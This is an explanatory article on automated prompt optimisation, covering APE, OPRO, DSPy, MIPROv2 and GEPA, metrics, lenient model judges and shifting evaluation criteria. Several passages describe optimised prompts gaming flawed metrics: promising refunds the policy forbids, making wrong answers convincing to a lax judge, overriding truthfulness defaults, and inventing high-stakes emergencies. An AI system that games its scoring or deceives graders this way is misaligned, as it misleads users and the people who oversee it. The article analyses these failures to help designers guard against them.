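# Automated prompt optimisation: how language models rewrite their own instructions, and who decides what the instructions say

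## What prompt optimisation is and where it came from

Automated prompt optimisation is the use of software to write and revise the instructions that a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) follows. A person supplies example tasks, a way of scoring the results and a first version of the instructions, which may be a single line. A language model usually writes new versions, and the software scores each one on the tasks and keeps the best. In this form the technique dates from about 2022. Researchers have since applied it to systems that answer questions, solve competition maths problems, check factual claims and remove personal details from requests before sending them to an outside model.

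*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper named after the optimiser it introduces, gives a clear example. One of its test systems answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches with the original question, summarises the results, writes a second search query for what is still missing, summarises again and then answers. The entire starting prompt for writing the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

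After optimisation for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the same step had about a page of rules. The page opens with an explanation that the first search used the original question and that the new query has to find documents the first search missed. The lessons that follow are that documents from the first search "often cover one entity or aspect", that the missing ones tend to concern something broader that the summary only mentions, and that just paraphrasing the question does not help. In one of the worked examples, the summary gives the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should ask about the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

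No person wrote those rules, and the Madeira case presumably comes from one of the practice questions. People did write the seed line, the order of the steps and the code that scored the results. The scoring code clearly influenced the finished page. At each stage it listed the relevant documents the system had not yet retrieved, and most of the page is about missing documents.

The system's score rose from 38 to 69 out of 100 on 300 questions that the optimiser had not used. The page of rules can't explain the whole gain, because the optimiser rewrote three of the system's four prompts. It left the fourth, for the second summary, unchanged.

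### The basic terms

A system prompt is standing text that a model receives before any user input and that sets its task and conduct. Prompts contain instructions, which state in words what to do, and sometimes demonstrations, which are worked examples of an input with its output. Optimisation starts from a seed prompt, which in the case above contained only instructions.

The question-answering system is a language-model program, which is ordinary code that calls one or more language models, each with its own prompt. Each call is a module. A rollout is one run of the whole program on one task, together with its score. The trace is the text produced during that run (reasoning, searches, outputs). The metric is the function that turns an output into a score. It can be a simple check for the right answer, or it can use a second language model as a grader. Some metrics also return feedback text,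 such as an error message or a list of missing documents.

The optimiser is the procedure that proposes new prompts, scores them and keeps the best. Each prompt being tested is called a candidate. The target model is the one that will follow the final prompt. Some optimisers also use a reflection model, which reads the failures and writes the revised prompt. The same model can do both jobs.

Optimisation also needs three separate sets of tasks. The optimiser uses the training set to write candidates and the selection set (most papers call it the validation set) to choose among them. The test set stays unseen until the end. For the Wikipedia questions, the three sets held 150, 300 and 300 tasks. Agrawal and colleagues used most of their rollouts to score candidates on the selection set, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach their best results.

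### The problem as a formula

With the model's weights fixed, the task of a prompt optimiser is to solve

$$\Pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu\big(\Phi(x;\,\Pi,\Theta),\,m\big)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\text{rollouts} \le B$$

The program $\Phi$ consists of modules and the code that connects them. It takes an input $x$, such as a question. $\Pi$ is the set of prompts, one for each module, and $\Theta$ is the set of weights, the numbers a model acquired in training. So $\Phi(x;\Pi,\Theta)$ is the program's output for that input with those prompts and weights. The metric $\mu$ takes this output and $m$, the information needed to judge it, such as the correct answer, a marking scheme or a set of software tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

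$\mathcal{T}$ is the distribution of tasks, roughly all those the system will be given in use, with common tasks weighted more than rare ones. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over that distribution. "Arg max" selects the prompts with the highest average score, and $\Pi^{*}$ denotes those prompts. $B$ is the limit on rollouts, needed because each one takes time and costs money.

Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has all of $\mathcal{T}$. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) define the goal as the mean score over a finite training set, which is closer to what an optimiser works with. A prompt that scores well on the training set can still do badly on the distribution.

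They also explain why the search is hard even on the sample. A prompt can be any string of text. Only the program as a whole is scored, so a wrong answer doesn't directly show which prompt caused it. The designer typically has few examples and a small budget. There are also no gradients, which in ordinary machine learning show which way to adjust each number to reduce the error. An optimiser therefore has to propose a small number of good candidates and work out which prompts raised or lowered the score.

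The metric $\mu$ is the only part of the formula that reflects what anyone wants. If a designer cares about tone, honesty or length but $\mu$ ignores them, they have no weight when the optimiser ranks its candidates. Some optimisers also let the designer ask the proposing model for prompts with certain qualities, such as brevity, but this only affects which candidates are scored, not how they are scored.

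### Changing the words and changing the weights

Older ways of adapting a model to a task change its weights, $\Theta$. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on examples of the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Prompt optimisers change the text of the prompt instead. *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, a survey of the field by Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), divides the adjustable parts of an AI system into numerical parameters, such as weights, and textual parameters, such as prompts.

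Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has a model attempt each task several times, 12 in most of these runs, and rewards each attempt according to how it compares with the others. They tested Qwen3 8B, a small model with public weights, on six benchmarks. Its average score was 45.2 without optimisation, 48.9 after GRPO with 24,000 rollouts (attempts) per benchmark, and 54.9 after GEPA, which changed only the prompts and used about 3,900. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems, by 38 to 32.

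The comparison probably favours prompts somewhat. According to the paper, other projects run GRPO for up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so stopping at 24,000 may be early, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small. The result is decent evidence that improving prompts is faster when rollouts are scarce, but weak evidence about which approach eventually scores higher.

Changing a model's weights requires access to them, which customers of most commercial models lack. Anyone on the team can read, edit or delete a prompt, and it affects the model only where someone inserts it, whereas new weights affect everything the model does afterwards. The two approaches can also be combined. Lee and colleagues describe BetterTogether, a method that alternates between optimising prompts and weights and outperforms optimising either one alone.

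### What else shapes a model's behaviour

A prompt acts on a model that its developer has already trained, and the large developers now publish documents about the conduct they are training towards. One is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic gives a crucial role in training its Claude models and treats as the final authority on how they should behave. It is separate from a system prompt. In *Claude's new constitution*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put its length at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

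System prompts are also drier and easier to change. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a line from the Opus 4.5 prompt about when to leave out bullet points and bold type, and notes that such text may change rapidly. Model developers write system prompts for their own chat products, as do companies that build products on those models. Anthropic accordingly distinguishes three "principals" whose wishes Claude has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users who type the requests.

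These sources can conflict, so developers also publish an order of priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. The *Model Spec* (2025) itself combines defaults with fixed rules that neither developers nor users can override. The fixed rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against contributing to catastrophic harm. Defaults for tone and style can change with the context, but developers or users can override those for truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction.

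A prompt optimiser normally rewrites the system prompt of the company deploying the model, or the prompts of the modules in that company's program. It doesn't change the model's weights, the published rules or the user's messages. OpenAI ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and the model receives the optimiser's text as the developer's, so that text has the company's full authority. An optimised prompt could therefore explicitly override a default on truthfulness if doing so raised the score, even though nobody at the company wrote that instruction.

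The fixed rules are supposed to hold whatever the prompt contains. But OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind the document and partly because no training can cover every situation. So the rules may not hold for every prompt an optimiser produces.

### From hand-written prompts to commercial optimisers

People wrote the first effective prompts by hand, through trial and error, and small differences in wording could change the results a great deal. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, one Google model scored 34.0% with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". Researchers already had automatic methods that used gradients to tune a prompt, but those needed access to a model's internals, and more and more models were available only through an API, which takes in text and returns text. In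 November 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which a language model proposes instructions from a few examples and the software keeps the one that scores best. APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks of one benchmark, with a typical score of 0.81 against 0.75. The paper also stated the problem as a maximisation for a single instruction and a single model, much like the formula above.

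The next year, optimisers appeared that learned from earlier attempts. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, showed the proposing model a list of past prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Their method, OPRO, produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which took the Google model to 80.2% on GSM8K. An instruction from the APE work, found with a different model, scored 58.8% there, well below the human-written phrase. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compared writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand. Their framework takes a whole program, a few training inputs and a metric, and returns an optimised program, at that stage mainly by collecting good demonstrations. In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on DSPy, introduced a successor, MIPRO, which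 tuned instructions and demonstrations together. They found that demonstrations often accounted for the largest gains, and that instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules.

A parallel line of work replaced bare scores with written criticism. In May 2023 Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, had a model describe the flaws in a prompt and then edit the prompt to fix them. They called the descriptions "gradients", by analogy with gradient descent. *TextGrad* (2024) extended the idea to systems with many parts, passing comments backwards from the final output to each component. GEPA followed in 2025, revising instructions based on recorded failures. On GPT-4.1 Mini it gained 12.2 points on average by changing instructions alone, compared with 5.6 for a later version of MIPRO that also tuned demonstrations. Agrawal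 and colleagues attribute this reversal of earlier results mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *GEPA* as an oral paper for 2026. By then companies were selling prompt optimisers as a feature of their AI platforms.

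## What the designer writes: the program, the metric and the feedback

Before an optimiser can run, someone has to set out the task in a form that software can work on. DSPy, the open-source framework from 2023, shows clearly what that involves because it separates what people write from what an optimiser may rewrite. It includes both MIPRO and GEPA.

Khattab and colleagues built DSPy because developers were assembling AI systems around long prompts found by trial and error, and a prompt that worked with one model or kind of input might fail with another. They proposed that the designer declare what each step takes in and returns. Software would then find the wording that gets a particular model to carry out each step.

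### Writing the program

Here is an invented DSPy program that answers refund requests, followed by the two lines that optimise it:

```python
class AnswerRefund(dspy.Signature):
    """Answer a customer's refund request."""
    request: str = dspy.InputField()
    order: str = dspy.InputField(desc="what they bought, and when it arrived")
    reply: str = dspy.OutputField()

class RefundAssistant(dspy.Module):
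    def __init__(self):
        self.answer = dspy.ChainOfThought(AnswerRefund)

    def forward(self, request, order_id):
        order = look_up(order_id)
        if order is None:
            return dspy.Prediction(reply="Please send us your order number.")
        return self.answer(request=request, order=order)

optimiser = dspy.GEPA(metric=refund_score, reflection_lm=strong_model, auto="medium")
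improved = optimiser.compile(RefundAssistant(), trainset=requests, valset=more_requests)
```

The first block is a signature. It names the inputs and the output, and the line in triple quotes is the instruction. A signature can be much shorter. In the 2023 paper, `question -> answer` is a complete signature, and `english_document -> french_translation` is enough to request a translation, because DSPy builds the prompt from the field names. According to *Signatures in depth* in DSPy's current documentation, if the designer writes no instruction, DSPy writes one in the form "Given the fields X, produce the fields Y." The seed prompt in the Wikipedia example has this form, so its designers probably chose the field names and let DSPy write the sentence.

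The signature doesn't specify how the model should do the task. That depends on the module, DSPy's term for anything from a single model call to a whole program. `Predict` asks the model for the reply directly. `ChainOfThought` has the model write out its reasoning first, in an extra output field placed before the designer's own. `ReAct` lets the model use tools. DSPy's *Composing your own module* explains that ordinary code repeats a `Predict` call until the model ends the loop or reaches a step limit, and a `ChainOfThought` call then writes the answer. The designer can swap one module for another without changing the signature.

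The part named `forward` is the control flow. Here it looks up the order, and if it finds none, it returns a fixed sentence without calling a model. Control flow can also contain loops. A fact-checker on DSPy's home page uses one model call to list the claims in an article, then makes another call for each claim.

The last line is the compile step. In DSPy, compiling returns a copy of the program with new prompts, whereas an ordinary compiler turns code that people can read into code that a machine can run. The optimiser determines which parts of the prompts change. The basic 2023 optimiser took its demonstrations from the steps of successful training runs, so the designer had to label only the final answers, and sometimes didn't need to label even those. GEPA replaces the instructions and, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, changes nothing else in the program.

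Khattab and colleagues reported large gains from short programs of this kind. GPT-3.5's score rose from 33% to 82% on school maths problems and from 32% to 46% on questions that need several searches, with no hand-written prompts. But these gains reflect both the compiling and the choice of modules, which people made. The results are good evidence that a designer can do without careful wording, but weaker evidence of how much the optimiser contributed.

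### Who decides what

In DSPy the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Part of the system | Who decides | Why, or how |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Designer | Reaches the optimiser only through the seed prompt, the tasks and the metric |
| Steps, branches and tools | Designer | Ordinary code, which the optimiser doesn't edit |
| Example tasks | Designer | Split into training and selection sets |
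| Metric and feedback text | Designer | A function the designer supplies |
| Field names, types and descriptions | Designer | Other code looks up outputs by field name, so renaming one would break the program |
| Text that must stay fixed | Designer | Has to sit somewhere the optimiser doesn't rewrite |
| Wording of the instructions, and the order of the points in them | Optimiser | Replaces the seed instruction as a whole |
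| Which demonstrations to include | Optimiser | Only with optimisers that use demonstrations |

Designers who want a sentence to stay fixed need to be careful where they put it. If the designer of the refund assistant adds "Never promise a refund after 30 days" to the line in triple quotes, the optimiser may change or remove it, because that is the line it rewrites. The sentence is safer in a field description, which GEPA and DSPy's other instruction optimisers leave unchanged, although the new instructions could still contradict it. Text that ordinary code inserts, like the request for an order number, is safer still.

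A designer can also protect a whole module. Once an optimiser has compiled one, DSPy marks it as finished, and later optimisers skip it. Model calls can also be protected by accident. DSPy's *Modules* explains that DSPy finds the model calls in a program by searching the program's stored attributes, so the optimiser misses a call that exists only inside a function. That call keeps its original prompt, perhaps without anyone noticing.

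The designer can also control the rewriting itself, though more loosely, by replacing the component that asks the reflection model for new instructions, for example to set a word limit. DSPy's sample code for this passes the limit to the model along with the request but never counts the words, so a designer who needs a strict limit has to add that check.

Commercial products may divide the work between people and the optimiser differently. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) describes a system in which people choose the starting version, the dataset and the evaluation criteria, then decide whether to apply a candidate. The optimiser can rewrite the instructions and the descriptions that tell a model when to use each tool, and it can compare different models. For some agents, it can also rewrite "skills". A company that has approved "prompt optimisation"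 may therefore have let the optimiser change more than the prompt, depending on which optimiser it bought.

### What a metric can and can't measure

A DSPy metric is an ordinary function that returns true, false or a number, and DSPy averages the results over all the tasks. If the function crashes on a task, DSPy by default gives that task a score of zero and carries on. This is sensible for a long run, but it can make a bug in the metric look like a bad prompt.

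The DSPy tutorial *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* gives a small example, a program that writes a haiku from a place, a season and a mood. The metric returns 0 if the haiku contains the season's name and 1 if it doesn't, because the designer wants the haiku to suggest the season through images. This preference is in the metric but not in the program's prompt, and the unoptimised program scores 30%. The optimiser is meant to add the preference to the prompt.

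The same function would give full marks to a shopping list or an empty reply, as long as the season's name was missing. The tutorial deliberately keeps the metric simple. Its closing page, DSPy's *Where to go next*, recommends using composite scores for real programs, guarding against keyword-stuffing, and checking that the metric captures what the designer cares about before running an optimiser.

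For short factual answers, designers usually check for an exact match with a reference answer. DSPy's version, described in its *Metrics and evaluation*, first puts both texts into lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it rejects "the US" when the reference is "United States", unless the designer has listed both, and it counts 3.5 and 35 as a match because it removes the decimal point.

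A softer version, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $p$, the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, with recall $r$, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

If the reference is "born in Paris" and the output is "not born in Paris", then $p$ is 3/4 and $r$ is 1, so the opposite of the right answer scores 0.86. Neither measure is much use for a page of text. DSPy's *Metrics*, an older guide, recommends that the metric for long outputs itself be a small program that checks several properties.

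That amounts to a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each. Code can check some of them, such as length, format or a banned phrase. Code is easy to inspect, but it applies a literal reading of the criterion, and people can mean different things by the same words. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers build checks for a system that picks out people, companies and other well-known names from tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained #Nike, the system shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted Nike listed without the # sign. The software wrote the same check for both, a search for the # character, which was right for only one of them.

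For criteria such as tone or completeness, designers mostly use a model judge, a language model that grades the output. One of the two judges included in DSPy measures how much of the reference answer the output covers and how much of the output the reference supports. During optimisation, this judge reduces its score to a pass or a fail, with the threshold at 0.66, so an answer that barely passes counts as much as a perfect one.

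Judges tend to be too generous. The study *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs and then had all 14 grade one another's feedback. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect. This matters a lot to an optimiser, which has to tell a better prompt from a worse one. If a judge accepts a share $a$ of right outputs and rejects a share $b$ of wrong ones, a prompt whose outputs are right with frequency $q$ will get a measured score of

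$$s = aq + (1-b)(1-q)$$

and the measured difference between two prompts is their true difference multiplied by $a + b - 1$. With 0.96 and 0.25 that factor is 0.21. A prompt that is right 70% of the time scores about 0.90, and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 0.94. Twenty points of real improvement come out as four, which random variation can easily hide.

This also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both prompts, which it might not. When the judge accepts three quarters of wrong answers, a prompt can score higher by making wrong answers more convincing or by spelling out the judge's rubric. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter, but a designer can find out only by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a set of outputs that includes wrong ones.

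As a cautionary example, Shankar and colleagues cite a paper in which MIT researchers claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's computer science exams. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

### The refund example

Even if every check is accurate, someone still has to combine them into a single number. Take the invented refund assistant and suppose its designer cares about two things, whether the reply resolves the customer's problem and whether it is polite. The metric is

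$$s = 0.6 \times \text{resolved} + 0.4 \times \text{polite}$$

The optimiser has produced two candidates, A and B. They are equally polite, and B resolves more problems. But 12% of B's replies promise refunds that the company's policy doesn't allow, compared with 1% of A's.

| | Resolved | Polite | Score | Replies outside policy | Score if a violation gets zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1% | 0.772 |
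| Prompt B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 12% | 0.766 |

With the original metric, the optimiser picks B by a wide margin, because promising refunds is a good way to resolve complaints and the metric doesn't measure compliance with policy.

The last column shows a revised metric that scores any reply that breaks the policy as zero. If violations are equally common among good and bad replies, A keeps 99% of its 0.78 and B keeps 88% of its 0.87, so A wins. That assumption probably overstates B's score, since the replies that break the policy are likely to be the ones that please the customer. If every such reply had previously earned full marks, B would fall to 0.75 and A only to 0.77.

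The designer meant to rule out improper promises, but the revised metric still lets the optimiser accept some in exchange for better results elsewhere. With violations spread evenly, B would win again if its violation rate fell to 11%, or about one reply in nine, because 0.87 × 0.89 is 0.774. One of the developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues distinguished criteria that can fail now and then from those that "must absolutely pass". An average can't enforce the second kind, so the designer needs a separate limit on the violation rate and has to reject any candidate that exceeds it, however well it scores.

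The optimiser can set anything the metric doesn't measure. In the first version, it set the company's refund policy, and the score of 0.87 didn't show this.

### From a score to feedback

The revised metric creates a new problem for optimisers that use a reflection model. A friendly reply that solved the customer's problem now scores zero, and the number gives no hint of the reason. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that metrics often generate useful text on the way to a score and then throw it away. When a program fails to compile, for instance, the compiler prints an explanation before the metric returns 0. They therefore extended the metric $\mu$ into a feedback function $\mu_f$, which returns the score together with a text:

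$$\mu_f(\text{output},\, m) = (\text{score},\ \text{feedback text})$$

A designer who returns a bare number can still use GEPA, but DSPy then fills in the text itself. For the refund reply, the reflection model would read:

> This trajectory got a score of 0.0.

It might conclude that the reply was too long, or too informal. A more useful text, invented here for the same reply, would be:

> The reply resolved the issue and was polite, but it broke policy by promising a full refund 45 days after delivery, when the limit is 30 days. The delivery date was in the order record.

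A reflection model can use this feedback to write a rule about checking the delivery date, because the text identifies the criterion that failed, the fact that made it fail, and where in the input the answer was. DSPy's developers give similar advice. For a search task, they suggest a list of documents much like the one in the Wikipedia example. For a task with several objectives, they suggest reporting each one separately so that trade-offs, such as between quality and privacy, are visible. If a program runs in stages, the feedback should identify the stage that failed. Much of this text already exists in logs, error messages and software tests, so the designer only has to pass it on.

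Feedback can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write low-level programs for an AMD chip, and their feedback function used each compiler error to look up relevant passages in technical manuals. With up to ten attempts per program, the unaided model's programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity. This rose to 16.33% when the model could consult the manuals as it worked, and to 26.85% with a single optimised prompt and no manuals. The researchers optimised the prompt on the same tasks they used for the final figures, so the results don't show how well it would work on new programs. But they suggest that expertise in the feedback can end up in the prompt.

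Mistakes in the feedback can get into the prompt the same way. GEPA's standard request to the reflection model is to put niche, task-specific facts into the new instruction, since the target model may not have them later. If the feedback function still contains last year's refund limit, the new prompt may well contain it too. Whoever writes the feedback is indirectly writing part of the prompt, and should probably check the feedback as carefully as they would a prompt.

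Feedback can also come from people. Where human graders have explained their ratings, the designer can attach the explanations to the training tasks, and these can cover things that nobody knows how to code. But the comments are about particular outputs, and every new candidate produces different outputs, often thousands in a single run. So human comments can guide the rewriting, but the scoring still has to be automatic. People are also unreliable at some kinds of scoring. Five of the nine developers in the study by Shankar and colleagues said that software could judge certain criteria, such as word count, better than they could.

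### Criteria that change while people grade

All of this assumes that the designer knows what a good output is before the run begins. Shankar and colleagues' main finding is that people often work this out only by looking at outputs.

The nine participants in the EvalGen study had all built systems on language models. Each was given a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known names from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, along with its outputs for 100 tweets. They had up to 40 minutes to use EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria for judging the outputs, the user edits them, and the software generates several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the software keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

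Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. One of these two also marked some outputs as bad to stay consistent with earlier marks, despite not thinking they were bad. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

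Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. The process is circular because people need criteria to grade, but they find those criteria by grading. Participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their own grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

A separate test of the software on two other systems gives some idea of how much automatic checks differ from human judgement. For a system that writes product descriptions, the checks chosen with human help caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. For a medical system, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs. A fully automatic method did no better on the medical system and worse on the product descriptions, where it caught 49% using more than twice as many checks. It also added criteria that people hadn't chosen, such as a neutral tone. Letting a model choose the criteria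 as well therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem, though two systems are a small sample.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their standards to what the model tended to produce, and different outputs would have led to different standards. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as common errors turn up, and to courts, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive. The study can't show whether they are right, because it was a single short session with nine volunteers, most of whom worked on a task that wasn't their own.

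A second study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), also found that people added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, especially criteria about formatting and readability. It raises the possibility that people may be reacting to peculiarities of the particular outputs they saw. If so, some of the new criteria are discoveries about what the designer wants and others come only from the choice of sample, and the designer can't easily tell which are which.

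Either way, a metric fixed in advance is unreliable, and an optimiser makes it more so. The designer normally writes the metric after reading outputs from the seed prompt, or no outputs at all. The optimiser then tries many new prompts, and the highest-scoring one may behave quite differently from the seed. It can fail in ways that nobody had seen when they chose the criteria. In the refund example, a designer who had only read replies from a cautious seed prompt might never have thought of improper promises, because those replies contained none.

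The remedy is to treat the metric as a draft. DSPy's advice is to improve metrics gradually, and one participant in the EvalGen study thought the software should force everyone to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. With an optimiser, that means reading a batch of outputs before the first run and another batch from the winning prompt afterwards, then revising the metric and running the optimiser again. The second batch should use a fresh sample of tasks, so that the revisions don't just fit the first batch. Each revision makes the old scores obsolete. B's 0.87 and A's 0.772 come from different metrics, so the designer has to score both prompts again under the new one before comparing them.

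## Optimisers that search over proposed instructions and examples

Once the metric exists, the designer has to choose an optimiser. The oldest kind learns almost entirely from scores. It doesn't need an explanation of why an output failed, as long as the metric gives better candidates higher scores.

The effect of wording is hard to predict, even for prompts that ask for almost the same thing. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts for school maths problems that both ask the model to solve the problem in steps and put its final answer between markers. With Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, one scored 37.6% and the other 53.8%. A model of that size can normally solve most of these problems, so part of the gap may come from answers that the scoring code couldn't find. An optimiser would choose the higher-scoring prompt whatever the reason for the gap.

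### APE and OPRO

APE, a 2022 method, gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs (five in the main experiments) and has it generate an instruction that could have produced them. It repeats this to build a pool of candidates. The software scores each candidate on a small sample of training tasks, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on new tasks, so that most of the computing goes to promising candidates. It then scores the last few on the whole training set and selects the best.

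Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model write variations on the surviving instructions. This raised the average quality of the pool, but the best instruction usually stayed the same, so they left this step out by default.

APE's main weakness is its dependence on the initial guesses. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried guessing instructions from examples on a set of hard reasoning and language tasks. With Google's PaLM 2 as the target model, the resulting instructions averaged 56.7%, while the unoptimised prompt "Let's think step by step" averaged 60.3%. The guessed instructions described the tasks well enough, but the model often answered without working through the problem.

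OPRO, unlike APE, shows the proposing model the scores of earlier instructions. The model receives these instructions in a list ordered from worst to best, along with a few sample tasks. In an example from *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), the list includes "The solution to this involves", with a score of 37, and "Let's solve the problem", with a score of 72. The model writes up to eight new instructions, the software scores them and adds them to the list, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the run reaches its limit.

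This works only if a model can find a pattern in a list of scores. Yang and colleagues tested that on mathematical problems with known answers. In one, the model had to find the two numbers that define a line through some data. When the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. In another, the models looked for the shortest route through a set of points. All three found the best route every time with 10 points, but none ever did with 50, where their routes were on average between 11% and 220% too long. Finding a good prompt is a different problem, but these results suggest that models can follow a simple trend and struggle when they have to make many choices at once.

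A stronger proposing model didn't necessarily produce better instructions. One Google target model scored 74.5% on school maths with GPT-4's best instruction and 79.9% with its own, "Break this down."

### Demonstrations from successful runs

DSPy's first optimisers collected their demonstrations by bootstrapping, so called because the program produces its own examples. DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* describes the procedure:

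1. Make a copy of the program, called the teacher. It can use a stronger model than the one that will do the job later.
2. Run the teacher on a training task, after removing that task from its own demonstrations so that it can't copy the answer.
3. Score the final output. If it passes, save the input and output of every module in that run.
4. Put some of the saved pairs into each module's prompt, and fill any remaining places with ordinary labelled examples. By default, a module gets up to four of the first kind and 16 demonstrations in total.

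In the Wikipedia system, for example, the optimiser treats any second search query that led to a right answer as good, so it can use that query as a demonstration.

That assumption can be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a program with faulty reasoning will still be right about half the time, and its reasoning then becomes an example to imitate. An unreliable metric causes the same problem, because some runs will pass by luck and become demonstrations. A partial remedy, which DSPy calls random search, is to build many sets of demonstrations (16 candidate programs by default), score each on the selection set and keep the best.

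### How MIPROv2 works

Instructions and demonstrations affect each other. On three of the 24 tasks in the APE experiments, adding demonstrations to the chosen instruction made the results worse. Zhou and colleagues had chosen those instructions by testing them without demonstrations. When they instead chose instructions by testing them with demonstrations, the problem mostly disappeared on two of the three tasks.

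Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed MIPRO for programs with several modules, which have more of these interactions. It separates writing the candidates from working out which ones helped. MIPROv2, the version now in DSPy, has three stages.

It begins by bootstrapping several sets of demonstrations for each module, as above.

Next, a language model writes several instructions for each module. According to DSPy's guide to MIPROv2, the model works from model-written summaries of the training data and the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip. In the original version, a model wrote the data summary by going through the training set in batches, noting patterns until it had nothing to add, and then condensing its notes to two or three sentences. The results were uneven, and the summary for a flower classification task ended with the questions "Is this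 correct? Can I improve this?"

The tips are meant to vary the instructions. One is to keep the instruction clear and concise, another is to include a persona, and another is to describe a high-stakes scenario in which the model has to solve the task. So an optimised prompt may include a claim that lives depend on the target model's answer because the software happened to pick that tip and the result scored well. A designer who doesn't want invented emergencies can turn the tips off.

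Finally, MIPROv2 searches for the best combination. In each trial it picks one instruction and one set of demonstrations for every module, runs the program on a random sample of tasks (35 by default), and records the average score. A statistical model, called a surrogate, uses the results so far to predict which combinations are worth trying next. Every few trials, MIPROv2 tests the combination with the best average so far on the full selection set. It returns the combination that scores highest on that full set.

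### A small search

Suppose a program has two modules, one that writes a search query and one that writes the answer. Each has five candidate instructions and five sets of demonstrations. The number of combinations is

$$5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5 = 625$$

Testing all 625 combinations on a selection set of 200 tasks would take 125,000 rollouts and twice as many model calls. A search of 40 trials, with 35 rollouts each, needs 1,400. A full evaluation on all 200 tasks after every fifth trial would add eight evaluations, or 1,600 rollouts. The total of 3,000 is 2.4% of what testing every combination would take, and the search covers at most 40 of them.

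So few trials can be enough because the combinations share parts. If the choices were evenly spread, each instruction and each set of demonstrations would appear in eight trials, so the surrogate can learn something about untried combinations.

MIPROv2 uses a surrogate called a tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides past trials into a small group with the best scores and a larger group with the rest. For an option $x$, it then compares how common $x$ is in each group:

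$$\text{promise}(x) = \frac{\ell(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the estimated frequency of $x$ among the best trials and $g(x)$ its frequency among the others. Suppose that after ten trials the best group has three and the other has seven. These are invented results for the answer module's five sets of demonstrations, with 1 added to every count so that a single bad trial doesn't rule an option out:

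| Demonstration set | Best three trials | Other seven | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | (1/8) ÷ (3/12) = 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0 | (3/8) ÷ (1/12) = 4.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | (2/8) ÷ (2/12) = 1.50 |
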